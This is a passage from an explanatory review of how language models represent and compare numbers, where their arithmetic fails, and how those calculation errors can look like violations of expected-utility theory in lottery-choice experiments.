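| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

The gap between the first two columns exaggerates how much information the models contained but didn't use in their answers, because the probe was trained on 8,000 solved problems, whereas each model was given one worked example. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same 8,000 problems, the models answered correctly 91.6% of the time on average, much closer to the probe's accuracy. Still, a probe this simple could not have succeeded unless the original model already contained information about the ranking.

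In their original answers, Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, so they were not really comparing the two. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the worked example, Llama 2 chose the first number every time, so it was copying the position of the example's answer. Giving the models up to five worked examples improved all of them, but the small ones stayed close to chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered 75 to 85% of those close pairs correctly.

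The added objective rewarded the model during fine-tuning for making the ranking easy to read from its internal representations:

total loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the ranking probe

Adding an extra term to the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, raised average accuracy from 91.61% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.83%, a gain of 3.22 percentage points. The base models averaged only 57.33%, although the paper's abstract describes the 3.22-point gain as a gain over them. Llama 3.1 got slightly worse, while Mistral, Qwen3 and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model made over two-thirds fewer errors than with ordinary fine-tuning.

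A model may therefore represent a number's magnitude without using it to answer. Yuchi and colleagues caution that their probes show only what a model represents, since they didn't alter the representations while it was answering. Their results are compatible with Levy and Geva's evidence that models use separate digits, because a model could represent both the digits and a rough size, and use either. Levy and Geva's probe for a number as a whole almost never recovered its exact value, but an estimate that was off by 2% would usually fail that test too.

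Lotteries rarely use scientific notation, but they may mix "$1.2 million" with "$950,000". A model has to convert one amount before comparing them, much as it does with 5.7 × 10² and 580. Yuchi and colleagues didn't test dollar amounts in mixed formats.

### Rules of thumb near a tie

Language models have the same difficulty with units of measurement. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the quantities were far apart, but their accuracy fell sharply when the quantities were nearly equal.

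An exact comparison has to combine the numbers with the sizes of their units. For numbers r₁ and r₂ with units of size s₁ and s₂, the margin between the quantities is

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first bracket is positive because 110 is larger than 1.2, and the second is negative because a centimetre is smaller than a metre. They almost cancel, leaving a margin of about −0.04 in base-10 logarithms.

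The researchers tested whether this exact margin or simpler cues better predicted how strongly a model favoured each answer. When the base version of Qwen3 4B compared metric lengths, the exact margin explained 69% of the variation over all questions, while two cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 82%. Among quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the exact margin explained 2%, partly because it hardly varies among near-ties. The two cues still explained 76%, which suggests that the model relied heavily on them. When the researchers altered the parts of the model's internal representations that matched either cue, its answers shifted in the expected direction.

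A choice between lotteries with one prize each has the same structure, with the payoff in place of the number and the probability in place of the unit. For lotteries A and B, from the first section, the margin is

(log 1,840 − log 1,090) + (log 0.37 − log 0.62) ≈ 0.227 − 0.224 = 0.003

A's larger prize and B's better odds almost cancel. If a model that answers without written working relies on two rough cues here too, its choice will depend on how it weights them and hardly at all on the true difference in expected value. This parallel is only a hypothesis, because Sasaki and colleagues did not test lotteries, and probabilities are numbers whereas units are words.

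### Where the number of digits changes

The step from 9 to 10, or from 99 to 100, adds a digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* examined whether models exaggerate the distance between numbers on either side of such a boundary. The study measured how far apart the internal representations of different numbers were in six small models, and compared two formulas for that distance:

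distance = |log x − log y|

distance = |log x − log y| + 1 if x and y have different numbers of digits

The formula with the extra 1 fitted better in every model, at every middle layer that the study treated as its main evidence. The improvement in fit was 4 to 13 times larger at 100 than at 10. At 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, the plain formula fitted better. The effect doesn't require a change in the number of tokens, since Llama 3 showed it at 10 even though it represents 9 and 10 with one token each.

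The distortion did not cause wrong answers. Four of the models picked the larger number at least 99.9% of the time, and the other two did no better than guessing because they chose by position. The distortion instead affected the confidence of the four accurate models, which was higher for pairs on opposite sides of a boundary than for equally distant pairs on the same side. Confidence here is the difference between a model's scores for the two possible answers. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, it averaged 8.39 for pairs on opposite sides and 7.77 for pairs on the same side.

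Even this effect may not come from the layers where the distortion is clearest. In the study, altering the same model's representations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers changed confidence by 0.62 at layer 5 but by only 0.02 at layer 16, where the boundary was much more distinct.

If expected values behave in the same way, a model will represent $99 and $101 as further apart than they are, which should make them easier to rank. The boundary effect therefore can't explain the 9.11 error, where both numbers have one digit before the point. The study used only whole numbers, so it doesn't show whether adding a digit after the point has any effect.

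### When a comparison error changes the choice

The 9.11 error can reverse a choice only if the two totals have the same whole-number part and the one with fewer decimal places is larger. Written calculations can easily produce such pairs, because a model may drop the final zero from a total such as 9.90. The error does not affect the choice between Lotteries A and B, because their totals, 680.80 and 675.80, have different whole-number parts.

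The two totals always differ by less than one unit. This difference is trivial when both are around $680, but choosing $1.11 over $1.90 gives up 42% of the value. If the amounts are in millions of dollars, choosing 1.11 over 1.9 gives up $790,000.

A researcher can check for this error by presenting the same pair of lotteries twice, with the totals written first as 9.11 and 9.9 and then as 9.11 and 9.90. The payoffs and odds are the same in both versions, so a model with a settled attitude to risk has no reason to change its choice. A switch from C to D would suggest that the model compared the totals wrongly in the first version. An experiment that supplies correct products should write both with the same number of decimal places, or the model could still rank them wrongly.

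## Errors in multiplying and adding without a calculator

The expected value of lottery A comes from a single product, 0.37 × 1,840, because losing pays nothing. On paper, most people would ignore the decimal point at first and multiply 1,840 by 37 in two parts, called partial products:

7 × 1,840 = 12,880

30 × 1,840 = 55,200

12,880 + 55,200 = 68,080

Because 0.37 has two digits after the decimal point, the last step is to move the point two places to the left, which gives 680.80.

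Each line involves smaller steps. To get 12,880, a person multiplies 7 by 4, writes the 8 of 28 and carries the 2, then multiplies 7 by 8, adds the 2, and so on. In the final addition, the hundreds column gives 8 + 2 = 10, so a 1 moves into the thousands column, where 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. Anyone who forgets that carry gets 67,080 and values A at $670.80, which is the error from the first section that puts A below B.

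Misplacing the decimal point causes a larger error. Moving it one place instead of two gives A a value of $6,808, and moving it three places gives $68.08. A rough estimate is enough to catch either mistake, since 37% is a little more than a third and a third of 1,840 is about 613.

### Answering at once or writing the steps out

A model that answers immediately must write the leftmost digits first, although the paper method produces them last. With single-digit tokens, it must write the 6 of 680.80 and then the 8, which depends on the carry from the hundreds column when 12,880 and 55,200 are added. With three-digit tokens, it must produce 680 in one step. It also cannot write down the two partial products, so it must either keep track of them internally or find the answer another way.

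When a model writes the steps out, the partial products become part of the text, and the model can read them back when it adds. It still has to calculate 7 × 1,840 internally, but that is easier than the whole problem. But each extra line is another chance to make a mistake, and a wrong partial product usually makes everything after it wrong. If a model got each of five steps right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole product right 95% of the time and the products for both A and B right only 90% of the time.

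### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how models do arithmetic internally, without written working. They studied two Llama 3 models and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, on problems with two numbers, such as 226 − 68. They concluded that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than a general method or memorised answers.

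Neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, carry out these rules. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one number, such as whether it is even. Each neuron adds a little to the score of the right answer, 158, and together they usually give it the highest score.

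About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to rules that a person can recognise. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which that rule applied, and by less on other problems.

They also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, slightly more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. But in total, those neurons gave the right answer a little less support. This suggests how a near miss could happen on a problem like 226 − 68. Rules for "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" would leave 158, 168 and 178 as candidates. If the remaining rules favoured 158 only weakly, the model might answer 168.

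The experiments used only whole numbers up to about 1,000, which these models read as single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens may work differently. A payoff of 1,840 is also outside the tested range, even for Llama 3.

### An estimate and a last digit

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described two parallel processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one process estimated the total at about 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

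This method works if the estimate is within 5 of the answer. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, an error of exactly 10. Levy and Geva found similar errors in Llama 3 8B, although on longer sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a way in which a network could find the last digit. They report that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The position around the staircase shows where a number falls in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits, and the height shows its size. To add two numbers, the model combines their rotations, much as moving a clock hand five hours on from 8 brings it to 1. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36°, so for 36 + 59

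6 × 36° + 9 × 36° = 216° + 324° = 540°

Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 180°, the position of 5. Levy and Geva's probes used the same circle of ten digits.

The proposed "Clock" method explains addition as combining rotations. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helical representation of numbers plays a part in multiplication, but adding two rotations wouldn't multiply 37 by 1,840, so a model would need an additional mechanism.

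### Carries from digits not yet written

A model that writes an answer from left to right has to anticipate carries from the columns to the right. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that models look only one column ahead.

The hundreds and tens digits are enough to determine the first digit of 147 + 293. The hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits add up to 13, which carries 1, so the answer starts with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units digits do. The units digits add up to 12, so the answer is 402, but a model that looks only at the hundreds and tens cannot determine whether it starts with 3 or 4.

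In general, let t be the sum of the digits in the next column and c the largest carry that could come into that column from the right. The carry out of the column is then between

⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + c) / 10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values are the same, the carry is certain. If they differ, the model has to guess. The largest possible carry c is 1 when adding two numbers and 3 when adding four, so more column sums force a guess as the list gets longer.

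Baeumel and colleagues used this rule to predict how often models would get the first digit right. They treated every column sum as equally likely, but 9 is the most common sum of two random digits. The last column of the table corrects for this by treating every digit as equally likely.

| Numbers added | Column sums that force a guess | Published prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
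| Two | 9 | 97.4% | 95% |
| Four | 7–9, 17–19 and 27–29 | 87.8% | 85% |

On sums of two three-digit numbers, Gemma 7B got the first digit right 97.1% of the time and Mistral 7B 94.6%. With one worked example in the prompt, they scored 98.0% and 97.5%. The researchers considered these figures close to the original prediction of 97.4%. But three of the four scores are above the corrected prediction, so the models probably did somewhat better than guessing when the tens digits added up to 9.

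Two other tests support the rule more strongly. The researchers wrote sets of 100 additions for different patterns of carrying, and both models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the tens added up to 9. They also fitted probes to the models' internal representations at the point where the models wrote the first digit. The probes identified the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, which suggests that the models had barely begun to compute it.

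Llama 3 8B writes three digits per token, so it has to work out all the digits of a three-digit answer at once. On six-digit sums, its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply when the carry into that digit started two columns to the right. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, for example, the carry that turns 222 into 223 starts in the tens column. This fits the off-by-one errors that Singh and Strouse found at the ends of tokens in GPT-3.5.

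A missed carry changes a digit by one, but the effect on the total depends on which digit it is. Suppose a lottery pays $294 or $510 with equal probability. The two prizes contribute $147 and $255 to its expected value of $402. A model that misses the carry into the hundreds column might write $302, which is about 25% too low. It would then reject the lottery in favour of a sure $350.

For lottery A, one column of lookahead is enough to add the partial products correctly, because the hundreds digits of 12,880 and 55,200 add up to 10. The model must first have both partial products, though, and Baeumel and colleagues studied only addition. They also left open whether larger models look further ahead.

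### Are wrong products close to the right ones?

A model that gets a product slightly wrong may still choose the lottery with the higher expected value. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) measured how often small models multiply incorrectly and what their errors look like. They gave five open models 16,991 multiplications of whole numbers, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. The prompt contained only the problem, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left no room for intermediate steps.

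| Model | Correct answers | Wrong tens digits that were odd or even like the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Nearly half of the problems involved multiplying two two-digit numbers, so the overall scores depend heavily on accuracy on those problems. Larger numbers were much harder for some models. Gemma's accuracy was 40% on two-by-two-digit products, 18% on two-by-three, 11.6% on two-by-four and 0.8% on three-by-four. Lottery A needs a two-by-four-digit product, 37 × 1,840, although the final zero makes it more like 37 × 184.

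The models were also less accurate when a problem involved more carrying. Bolton and colleagues sorted the problems into three groups by the number of columns that carry into the next: none, one or two, and more than two. By this count, 37 × 1,840 is in the hardest group, with three such columns, and 62 × 1,090 is in the middle group, with two. A model may therefore be more likely to get A's product wrong than B's.

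To measure how far off a wrong answer was, the researchers calculated its relative error:

relative error = |model's answer − correct answer| / correct answer

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. An error of that size, like most of GPT-3.5's addition errors, could reverse the choice between A and B, but not a choice between lotteries whose expected values are far apart.

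Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers had an average relative error of 1.1%. Relative errors can't be negative, so at most 11% of those answers can be off by 10% or more, though a few could be off by much more. Gemma and Llama were wrong far more often than Qwen3.5-2B and may also have been further off. The problems used only whole numbers, so none of the models could misplace a decimal point.

Qwen3.5-2B's errors were concentrated in the middle digits of its answers. When multiplying numbers of up to two digits, it gave about 3,000 wrong answers, and 2,920 of them had the wrong tens digit. When multiplying three-digit numbers, it gave about 2,200 wrong answers, and 1,670 had the wrong hundreds digit. For example, a wrong tens digit could change the answer to 99 × 55 from 5,445 to 5,425, an error of 0.4%.

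We would expect this pattern if a model estimates the size of a product and works out its last digit separately. The estimate would mostly determine the leading digits, and the middle digits would be the least constrained. Bolton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that some layers in older models approximate the size of an answer while others calculate remainders. Bolton's team did not examine the internal workings of the Qwen models, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

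When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time. A random wrong digit would have the correct parity 44.4% of the time, since four of the nine other digits share it. The two other Qwen models showed a weaker version of this pattern, and Gemma and Llama showed none. The pattern may reflect how the Qwen models represent numbers, but low accuracy could also have hidden it in Gemma and Llama.

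The pattern disappeared in the largest products. Of the wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one. There were few of these errors, but they change the product substantially when they affect the first digit. If a model wrote 58,080 instead of 68,080 for 37 × 1,840, it would value lottery A at $580.80, almost 15% too low.

Carries seem a natural explanation for errors that are off by one. In 2026, Wen and colleagues proposed that models represent a carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. For the thousands column in 12,880 + 55,200, the quantity is

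10/10 + 8/100 + 0/1,000 = 1.08

which rounds down to a carry of 1. If a little noise in the model's representations pushed it below 1, the model would lose the carry and value A at $670.80. Wen and colleagues found that errors in adding ten-digit numbers clustered near such boundaries.

Bolton and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3.5-2B's multiplications of two-digit numbers. It predicted the error rates less well than assuming the same rate everywhere (R² = −1.74). They suggest that carries from several partial products become entangled. The theory could still apply when a model writes out the partial products and then adds them, because that last step is ordinary addition.

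### Tests on expected values themselves

Calculating an expected value usually involves decimals, and often more than one product. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tested this on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from that year. They wrote two sets of 20,000 equations, each of which added or subtracted two products, as in

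30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93

Payoffs ranged from 0 to 300, and both payoffs and probabilities could have two decimal places. One set used numbers drawn evenly from the whole range. The other used numbers chosen to resemble those in everyday life, where small amounts are more common than large ones and people describe events as very likely or very unlikely more often than as something in between.

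Zhu and colleagues compared Llama with Arithmetic-GPT, a tiny model of about 10 million parameters that they had trained solely on a million equations of this kind.

| Model | Evenly spread numbers | Everyday numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 21.0% | 38.8% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, trained on evenly spread numbers | 82.6% | 93.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, trained on everyday numbers | 93.9% | 97.8% |

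Llama's score is the share of answers with the correct whole-number part, while Arithmetic-GPT's is the average probability the model assigned to the exact answer, to two decimal places. Llama's measure is more lenient, so the difference is unlikely to explain its lower scores. Arithmetic-GPT had the advantage of being trained on the same type of equation. Its success suggests that a language model can learn to calculate expected values accurately, at least within a limited range, and that Llama's errors had more to do with its training than with the limits of language models in general.

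Llama's score doesn't show how many choices between lotteries the model would get wrong. An answer of −193.10 to the equation above would count as an error, although it is off by less than 0.1%. If most of Llama's wrong answers were that close, it would still have ranked most pairs of lotteries correctly.

Zhu and colleagues suggested that people may depart from expected value because they miscalculate it, and tested whether Arithmetic-GPT's internal representations could predict human choices. In the version trained on everyday numbers, the representations explained 57.7% of the variation in human choices between gambles held back for testing. When the researchers removed the answers from the training equations and randomised the signs, the figure fell to 38.5%. Learning to calculate expected values therefore made the model's representations more useful for predicting human choices. This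 isn't direct evidence that people miscalculate, because the researchers fitted the predictions to human choices. They also caution that the link between a model's arithmetic and its fit to human data needs more study.

*STEER*, a set of tests of economic rationality from the same period, separates calculating from choosing. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *STEER*, tested 14 models, of which the best was GPT-4 Turbo. One type of question asks for an expected utility. If a treatment has a 40% chance of recovery, with a utility of 50, and failing to recover has a utility of 15, the answer is

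0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 15 = 29

In another type of question, the model must choose the option with the highest expected utility, treating money as worth its face value. In one example, job P pays $75,972, and job Q pays $69,183 plus a 55.34% chance of a $15,882 bonus. Q is worth $77,972.10 on average, but a rough estimate is enough to choose it. The chance of the bonus is worth more than half of $15,882, or $7,941, which exceeds the $6,789 difference in salary. A model that can't calculate expected utilities exactly could therefore still do well at maximising them.

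Raman and colleagues report that models almost always did worse on an advanced skill than on the simpler skills it depends on, and they count calculating an expectation among the skills needed for maximising utility. GPT-4 Turbo scored about three-quarters of the way from guessing to perfect answers on basic questions, which include calculating expected values, and about half of the way at the two difficulty levels from which the paper takes its examples of maximising utility. The comparison is only a rough guide because both groups of questions also test other skills. Questions about maximising utility are also longer and involve at least two options, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

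GPT-4 Turbo's ability to pick the best option also depended on the subject. It did worst on choices between medical treatments, where its answers became less consistent but didn't lean towards or away from risk. The researchers suspect that the model's developers had trained it to treat medical topics as sensitive. Unless the medical questions had harder numbers, arithmetic alone can't explain the difference.

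All the models did better overall when Raman and colleagues asked them to explain their reasoning. The gains were largest on easier questions and on questions about biases in risky choices. As with Tak and colleagues' results, better arithmetic may account for only some of the improvement.

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B-Instruct are now several generations old. Judging by the results of Ni and of Ge and colleagues, newer models probably calculate expected values much more accurately when they write out their working. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use tools for larger calculations, but still make mistakes. Their own results for 2026 models come from small models that answer immediately, where miscalculation is still easiest to find.

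## How a calculation error turns into an apparent preference violation

A wrong product changes a choice only if it changes which total is larger. Take the lotteries from the first section again. A pays $1,840 with probability 37% and is worth $680.80, and B pays $1,090 with probability 62% and is worth $675.80. Let e_A and e_B be the model's errors, meaning its figure for each lottery minus the correct one. A model that picks the larger total will choose B when

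e_B − e_A > EV(A) − EV(B)

The right-hand side is the EV gap of $5. If the model writes $670.80 for A and gets B right, e_A is −10 and the left-hand side is 10, so one wrong digit reverses the choice. If the model also undervalues B by $10, the errors cancel and it still chooses A. The choice flips only if the errors differ by more than the gap, in the direction that favours the worse lottery.

### How often random errors flip a choice

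A flip rate requires an assumption about the errors. The simplest is that each total has its own random error, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that the two errors are independent. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of s√2, so

P(flip) = Φ(−gap / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With s = $5, this is Φ(−0.707), or about 24%.

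| Standard deviation s | Flips with a gap of $5 | Flips with a gap of $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.02% | 36% |
| $2 | 4% | 43% |
| $5 | 24% | 47% |
| $10 | 36% | 49% |

The rate depends only on the ratio of the gap to s, and it never exceeds 50%. Errors that tend to go in the same direction flip fewer choices, so a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would lower the 24% to 16%.

Economists use similar models for people, who also sometimes choose differently when they face the same choice twice. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) adds a random error to the expected utility of each lottery and cites evidence that people are consistent in about 75 to 85% of repeated risky choices. A model with a 24% flip rate would repeat its choice between A and B only 64% of the time, because the two lotteries are so close.

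### A false common-ratio effect

Under the independence axiom, dividing both probabilities by the same number should not change a preference. Dividing them by ten makes A a 3.7% chance of $1,840, worth $68.08, and B a 6.2% chance of $1,090, worth $67.58. The gap shrinks to $0.50. If s stays at $5, the model now picks the worse lottery about 47% of the time.

The table shows how often each pair of choices occurs, depending on whether the errors stay the same size or shrink with the totals.

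| Original pair, then scaled-down pair | s stays at $5 | s falls to $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 40% | 58% |
| B, then B | 11% | 6% |
| A, then B | 36% | 18% |
| B, then A | 13% | 18% |

With errors of constant size, about 49% of the paired choices look like violations of independence, although the model always picks the option with the higher calculated expected value. The violations look systematic because one direction is almost three times as common as the other. With errors that shrink, the rate is about 36% and the two directions are equally common.

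*How common is the common-ratio effect?* describes the usual pattern as choosing the safer option in the original pair and the riskier one in the scaled-down pair. A is the riskier option because it has the larger prize and the worse odds, so choosing A and then B is the reverse pattern. Which pattern the errors produce more often depends on which lottery is worth more. If B paid $1,106, it would be worth $685.72, and the same errors would produce the usual pattern about 36% of the time and the reverse about 13%.

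This problem is central to a dispute about the Allais paradox, a set of choices that Maurice Allais used in 1953 to argue against expected utility theory. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) gives an example in which a chooser compares $10 for sure with a 90% chance of $30. The expected utilities are 8 and 10.8, and each has a random error between −1 and 1. The errors are too small to close the gap, so the chooser never takes the $10. Dividing both probabilities by four lowers the expected utilities to 2 and 2.7. Errors of the same size now make the chooser take the $10 option 21% of the time.

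Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a different model of randomness, in which the error belongs to the payoff:

value of a lottery = p × (u(x) + error)

Here p multiplies the error as well as the utility, so scaling down the probabilities leaves the choice rates unchanged. For example, if a model misreads A's $1,840 payoff as $1,540, the error lowers A's calculated expected value by $111 in the original pair and by $11.10 in the scaled-down one.

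Dividing by ten also leaves the digits of a product unchanged, since 0.37 × 1,840 and 0.037 × 1,840 both come from 37 × 1,840 = 68,080. A model that loses a carry gets 670.80 in one case and 67.08 in the other, so this error shrinks by a factor of ten too. Rounding error does not shrink with the totals, so a model that rounds to whole dollars compares 681 with 676 in the original pair but 68 with 68 in the scaled-down pair. Halving the probabilities gives totals of 340.40 and 337.90, which have different digits from the originals, so the model may make different mistakes.

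### Comparing majorities instead of rates

Echenique and Tserenjigmid distinguish two tests of independence. The weak test requires the chooser to pick A equally often in both pairs, while the strong test requires only that the same option be chosen more than half the time in both. The noisy model picks A 76% of the time in the original pair and 53% in the scaled-down pair, so it fails the weak test but passes the strong one.

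The strong test therefore avoids a false alarm here, but a researcher would have to repeat the scaled-down choice about 850 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a majority for A. With 11 repetitions, B would get the majority more than 40% of the time.

In experiments on people, the choice of test greatly affects how often the common-ratio effect appears. Of 143 experiments that Echenique and Tserenjigmid reviewed, 79% showed the effect under the weak test. Under the strong test, 41% showed it and 7% showed the reverse.

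They also simulated a chooser who really violates expected utility by overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones. This chooser reversed its preference in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of payoffs and probabilities. In all 383, the expected values in the original pair were within about 20% of each other. An experiment therefore has to use lotteries with fairly close expected values to find a genuine common-ratio preference, but a small arithmetic error is also most likely to reverse a choice between such lotteries.

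### Errors that repeat

These rates assume that the model makes a new, independent error each time it calculates a total. But an error can also be repeatable, meaning that the model makes it every time it sees the same problem. Suppose the model always writes $670.80 for A in the original pair and $67.08 in the scaled-down pair. It then chooses B both times, so it never violates independence but appears slightly risk-averse.

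If the model instead makes the error only in the original pair, it chooses B and then A every time, which is the usual common-ratio pattern at a rate of 100%. Repeating the questions doesn't expose the error, and the strong test rejects expected utility. Nothing in the choices distinguishes this model from one that genuinely prefers safety when the probabilities are large.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such a mistake a self-consistent error, meaning that the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 more randomly sampled answers all have the same meaning. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several experimenters ran GPT-4.1 on GPQA, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. The model was confidently wrong for every experimenter on 28% of the distinct cases. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, confident errors often had no single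 stable wrong number. Written totals may behave more like the AIME answers, and a bare "A" or "B" more like the GPQA answers, which changed with the order of the options.

A researcher can look for repeatable errors by changing the payoffs slightly, for example to $1,843 and $1,092. This changes the digits of the products but should not change a preference. Over many such variants, an error tied to particular digits would affect only some pairs.

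### Cycles among close lotteries

Lottery E pays $860 with probability 78%, so its expected value is $670.80. The correct order is A, B, E, with $5 between adjacent lotteries. A model that calculates each expected value once and reuses it in every comparison can't produce a cycle, however bad its arithmetic, because three different numbers always have an order. A cycle requires the errors to change from one comparison to the next.

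With new errors each time and s = $5, the model picks A over B 76% of the time, B over E 76%, and A over E 92%. The chance that its three choices form a cycle is

0.76 × 0.76 × 0.08 + 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.92 ≈ 10%

A model that chose at random would form a cycle 25% of the time.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains that a rational chooser's answers can vary because the chooser holds one order and makes errors, or because the chooser holds several orders and uses different ones on different occasions. Miscalculation is an example of the first. Counting cycles doesn't distinguish either case from intransitive preferences. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, made a similar objection to an index of intransitivity that wasn't based on any model of choice. They reclassified the participants using the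 two statistical criteria that Song and colleagues later applied to Llama models. The noisy chooser of A, B and E satisfies both criteria.

Arithmetic errors can look like preference violations under a stricter criterion. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that the model pick A over E at least as often as it picks A over B and at least as often as it picks B over E. The paper found significant violations for every model on every dataset, including one of moral dilemmas, and concluded that noise around a single ranking could not explain them.

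The paper assumes that every random utility model, in which each option has a value plus a random error, satisfies this criterion. That is true when the errors are independent and equally spread, but not in general. Suppose a language model always calculates the values of B and E correctly, but its error for A has a standard deviation of $10. It picks A over B 69% of the time, B over E every time, and A over E only 84% of the time. It fails the criterion because 84% is less than 100%, even though it has a single ranking and only makes mistakes about A. This could matter a great deal for lotteries, because some products are harder to calculate than others, but it hardly matters for moral dilemmas that need no arithmetic.

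Researchers who fit these models to language models' answers know that the noise is uneven. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which treats cycles in language models' judgments mainly as random error, acknowledges that error rates vary with question difficulty and that the spread differs between comparisons. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gives each outcome its own average utility and variance, and uses the overall fit to measure how coherent a model's preferences are. It reports that preferences become more transitive as models get larger. Where the options contain amounts and probabilities, better arithmetic in larger models could produce part of that trend.

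### Dominated choices

Suppose a model has to choose between A and the lottery from the first section that pays $1,900 on the same draws. That lottery is worth $703, which is $22.20 more than A. With s = $5, the model would take A, the dominated option, less than once in a thousand choices. If the better lottery paid $1,850 instead, the gap would be only $3.70, and the model would choose wrongly about 30% of the time.

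People rarely choose a dominated option when the dominance is easy to see. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, point out that random error in the final comparison would produce far more violations than experiments find, whereas random variation in a person's attitude to risk would produce none, because the dominant option is better whatever that attitude is. They conclude that models of human choice need both kinds of noise.

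When two lotteries have the same odds, a language model can compare the payoffs, $1,850 and $1,840, without multiplying. It would then choose wrongly only if it misread or misranked the payoffs. Misreading the shared probability would not change the choice, as long as the model used the same wrong figure for both lotteries. Frequent violations between nearly identical lotteries would therefore suggest that a model values each one separately, with different errors.

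### A false estimate of risk aversion

In a choice between A and B, every arithmetic mistake that changes the model's choice leads it to pick B, the safer lottery. A model that miscalculates will therefore look risk-averse if the riskier option has the higher expected value in every pair on the test, and risk-seeking if the safer option always does. These errors roughly cancel when the test has equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, with gaps in expected value of similar size.

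A repeatable error can produce an exact but false measurement. Suppose a researcher asks for A's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model values as much as the lottery. A risk-neutral model should answer $680.80. With the power utility x^ρ, the certainty equivalent is

0.37^(1/ρ) × 1,840

An answer of $670.80 implies ρ ≈ 0.985, which is close to risk-neutral. An answer of $580.80, which also has one wrong digit, implies ρ ≈ 0.86, which the researcher would report as moderate risk aversion.

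Random errors can also bias an estimate when they pass through a nonlinear formula. Bhatia and Loomes consider a choice between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10. The chooser's utility exponent averages 0.9, which is slightly risk-averse, but varies between 0.4 and 1.4 from one choice to the next. Because variation above the average changes the utilities more than variation below it, and because the final response is also noisy, the chooser takes the gamble 53% of the time and looks risk-seeking. When they simulated many choices and fitted a model that ignored variation in the exponent, a chooser with an average exponent of 1 appeared risk-averse.

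Khaw, Li and Woodford (2017), in *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias*, go further and propose that some human risk aversion comes from imprecise perception of the payoffs. They start from a participant in a 1951 experiment who needed a potential gain of more than 5.5 cents to risk losing 5 cents on a 50-50 bet. If that reflected the person's utility for money at every level of wealth, the person would also have to refuse a 50-50 bet between gaining unlimited wealth and losing 84 cents. In their theory, the person has only a noisy impression of the amounts. Under the decision rule that earns the most on average given this noise, the person accepts a bet only when it looks better than fair.

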